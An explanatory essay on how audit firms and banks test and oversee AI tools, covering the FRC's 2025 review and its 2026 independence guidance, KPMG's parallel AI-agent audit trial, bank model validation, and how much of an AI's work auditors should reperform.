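The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) covers how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools. According to the review, all six tested whether a tool worked as intended before using it, for example by comparing its output with the expected output. But none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Their monitoring was mostly counting how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes.

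Raconteur reported this as a finding about AI, but the review covered both AI and other automated tools, including ordinary data analysis. The evidence also came from 2024, when the firms used generative AI mainly for things like chatbots that assist staff. Some firms may have started measuring since then.

A contract-reading tool can pass its tests while audits get worse, if staff read fewer contracts and the tool misses more than they used to. To find out whether this has happened, a firm would have to compare the errors found with and without the tool, or count the errors that came to light after the audit.

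The FRC also found weaknesses in how firms retested tools. Most retested a tool only when it changed, and they typically relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. One firm required a new approval at least every three years. A supplier can replace a language model several times in that period, so the interval might suit only more stable programs.

### When the auditor's AI gives advice

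An AI system that has read all 500 contracts might also notice that the company gives away too much maintenance. If the auditor advises the company to change its prices or billing system, she may have to audit the results of her own advice next year, and her firm gains a reason to please the client.

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance in November 2026 to help audit firms stay independent while they use technology, including AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). Sharing AI-derived insights can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence, but the guidance doesn't ban AI (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*). The FRC also warned firms not to exaggerate their AI to sell additional services (Hodge, 2026, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks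 of hyping AI insights*).

Telling the company that ten contracts are in the wrong year is an ordinary part of an audit. The difficult cases will probably lie between that and business advice, such as explaining how to fix the model that made the mistakes.

### KPMG's parallel audit

The same week, KPMG described an experiment called Project Exponential. More than 100 AI agents reviewed the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized UK-listed companies, while KPMG's accountants carried out the normal audit. The Irish Times reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, suggested next steps and drafted conclusions. An audit partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG based its actual opinion only on the normal one.

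Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that in several cases the AI went much deeper than the regular team and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area a person had to intervene because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. People also set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the business and previous audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions.

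KPMG declined to say exactly how many people worked on the experiment, or whether the time savings would lead to lower fees. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that KPMG had not answered a request for details by publication. Neither report gives the number of errors each audit found, the number of false alarms, or the hours people spent on the AI version. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the AI audit was better or cheaper.

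A parallel run is reperformance of the whole task at the same time as the original. It is a good way to test a new system because nobody depends on its results, and a person can investigate each disagreement.

But it is hard to check an AI's work against an ordinary audit. If the accountants reperform 60 of the 500 contracts and the AI reads all 500, there is no human result for the other 440. When the AI reports an error in one of those, someone has to read the contract to find out whether the error is real. When it reports none, the audit can't show whether it missed one.

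One success is also weak evidence about other clients. A system that reached the wrong opinion on half of all companies would still pass a single trial half the time. And if the company's accounts were already right, a system that approved everything would have reached the right opinion too. Eversheds Sutherland report that only 14 of the 248 entities whose published accounts the FRC reviewed in 2025–26 had to restate anything. Draft accounts will contain more errors, because published accounts have already been through the normal checks, but many trials could still involve no serious error.

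The trial is better evidence about individual steps. If the AI and the accountants independently reached the same answer on 60 contracts, that is fair evidence that the AI can read this company's contracts. But another company may use different wording or have messier records. Burnet herself said that few companies have data clean enough for the agents.

KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits, which will help. But even if all 20 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. KPMG could learn more from each trial by including old audits in which people found a material misstatement, or by planting errors in copies of the accounts.

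### How banks validate models

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for much longer with the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. Before a bank relies on such a model, people who didn't build it test it in a process called model validation.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that divided model validation into three parts: examining whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model gives a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default and 5% of them default, the bank knows something is wrong.

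That guidance predates generative AI. It defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits language models poorly. A system that estimates losses from contracts would meet the definition, but one that summarises the contracts for a lending officer might not, even though a bad summary could lead to the same bad loan as a bad estimate.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that banks should validate the whole application rather than approve it because its model scored well on a test. In the revenue example, the software that finds the documents might give the model the original contract without the later amendment. The model would then give a wrong answer even if it read the contract perfectly, and a benchmark that supplies the correct document can't reveal this.

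They propose that validators check the data, the design, the performance, the rules for using the system, and the software it runs on. They also recommend examining the steps behind an answer, since a system can reach a right answer from the wrong source. To locate a fault, a validator can rerun the task with one part held fixed. For example, if the model gets the contract right when given the correct documents, the search is at fault.

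Payzun and colleagues would treat a switch to a new model as a controlled change, even if the new model scores better on benchmarks. The bank would rerun accepted cases, known failures and high-risk cases before switching. For systems whose errors could do serious harm, they recommend a period in "shadow mode", in which the system works on real cases without affecting them, much as KPMG's agents did.

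This is good advice, and the paper bases it on its authors' work at Prometeia, a company that validates such systems for financial institutions. But the paper reports no experiment and doesn't show that systems validated this way fail less often. Its central claim probably doesn't need an experiment, though, because a test of one component can't detect faults in the others.

Banks can compare a tool's results with actual outcomes because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. Auditors would find this hard to copy, since they may never learn of a misstatement they missed. Tests on cases with known answers are therefore more important in auditing than in lending.

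### Must a person repeat the critical work?

A July 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq recommends letting AI outputs support analysis but not counting them as audit evidence. It argues that a conclusion must be traceable and reproducible, while a model's answer can change with the prompt or a software update. An auditor who can't reproduce a result needs additional procedures, which use up some of the time she saved by using AI.

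Akber Datoo, who runs a legal data consultancy, told Raconteur that auditors who can't explain an AI's decisions don't truly have oversight of the audit. In the same article, Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics doubted that firms could ever prove a tool detects everything regulators expect it to.

The regulators' published positions are less strict. The FRC insists that auditors remain accountable but lets them decide how much to check, and the PCAOB accepts automated tests of every item. Mark Babington of the FRC told The Irish Times that auditors need to be able to explain how they used a technology, "challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence". An auditor can do that without redoing all the work, just as audit partners already answer for work by junior staff that they haven't redone.

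Reproducibility also matters less when an auditor can verify the answer itself. If a tool reports that contract 212 includes maintenance, she can read the clause, whether or not the tool would find it again. Reproducibility matters more for the contracts where the tool reports no problem, because she has no particular clause to look up. Human auditors don't meet Walsh's standard either, which is why they offer only reasonable assurance.

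The best argument for the strict view is that firms haven't shown that their tools are good enough. A firm can reasonably treat tested tools and sampling as sufficient if it knows how often its tool misses an error. The FRC's review suggests that, at least in 2024, the largest firms knew that their tools worked as designed but not whether the tools improved audits.

For the revenue test, reperforming only some of the contracts seems best. Suppose a person takes half an hour to reperform each one, so all 500 would take 250 hours. She could instead reperform the 50 that the tool flagged or that are unusually large, plus a random 60 of the other 450, in 55 hours. If all 60 are correct, she can be 95% confident that at most 20 of the 450 are wrong. At an average of 25,000 each, the error would be 500,000, which is below the 600,000 that would be material. She would probably want a larger sample,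 because other parts of the accounts will contain errors too.

Repeating the most critical judgement takes much less time than this. That judgement is whether maintenance counts as a separate service under the company's standard contract, and it affects all 500 machines. A person can read the contract and decide herself in an afternoon. If the company's model and the auditor's model both got it wrong, revenue could be 12.5 million too high even though their results matched.
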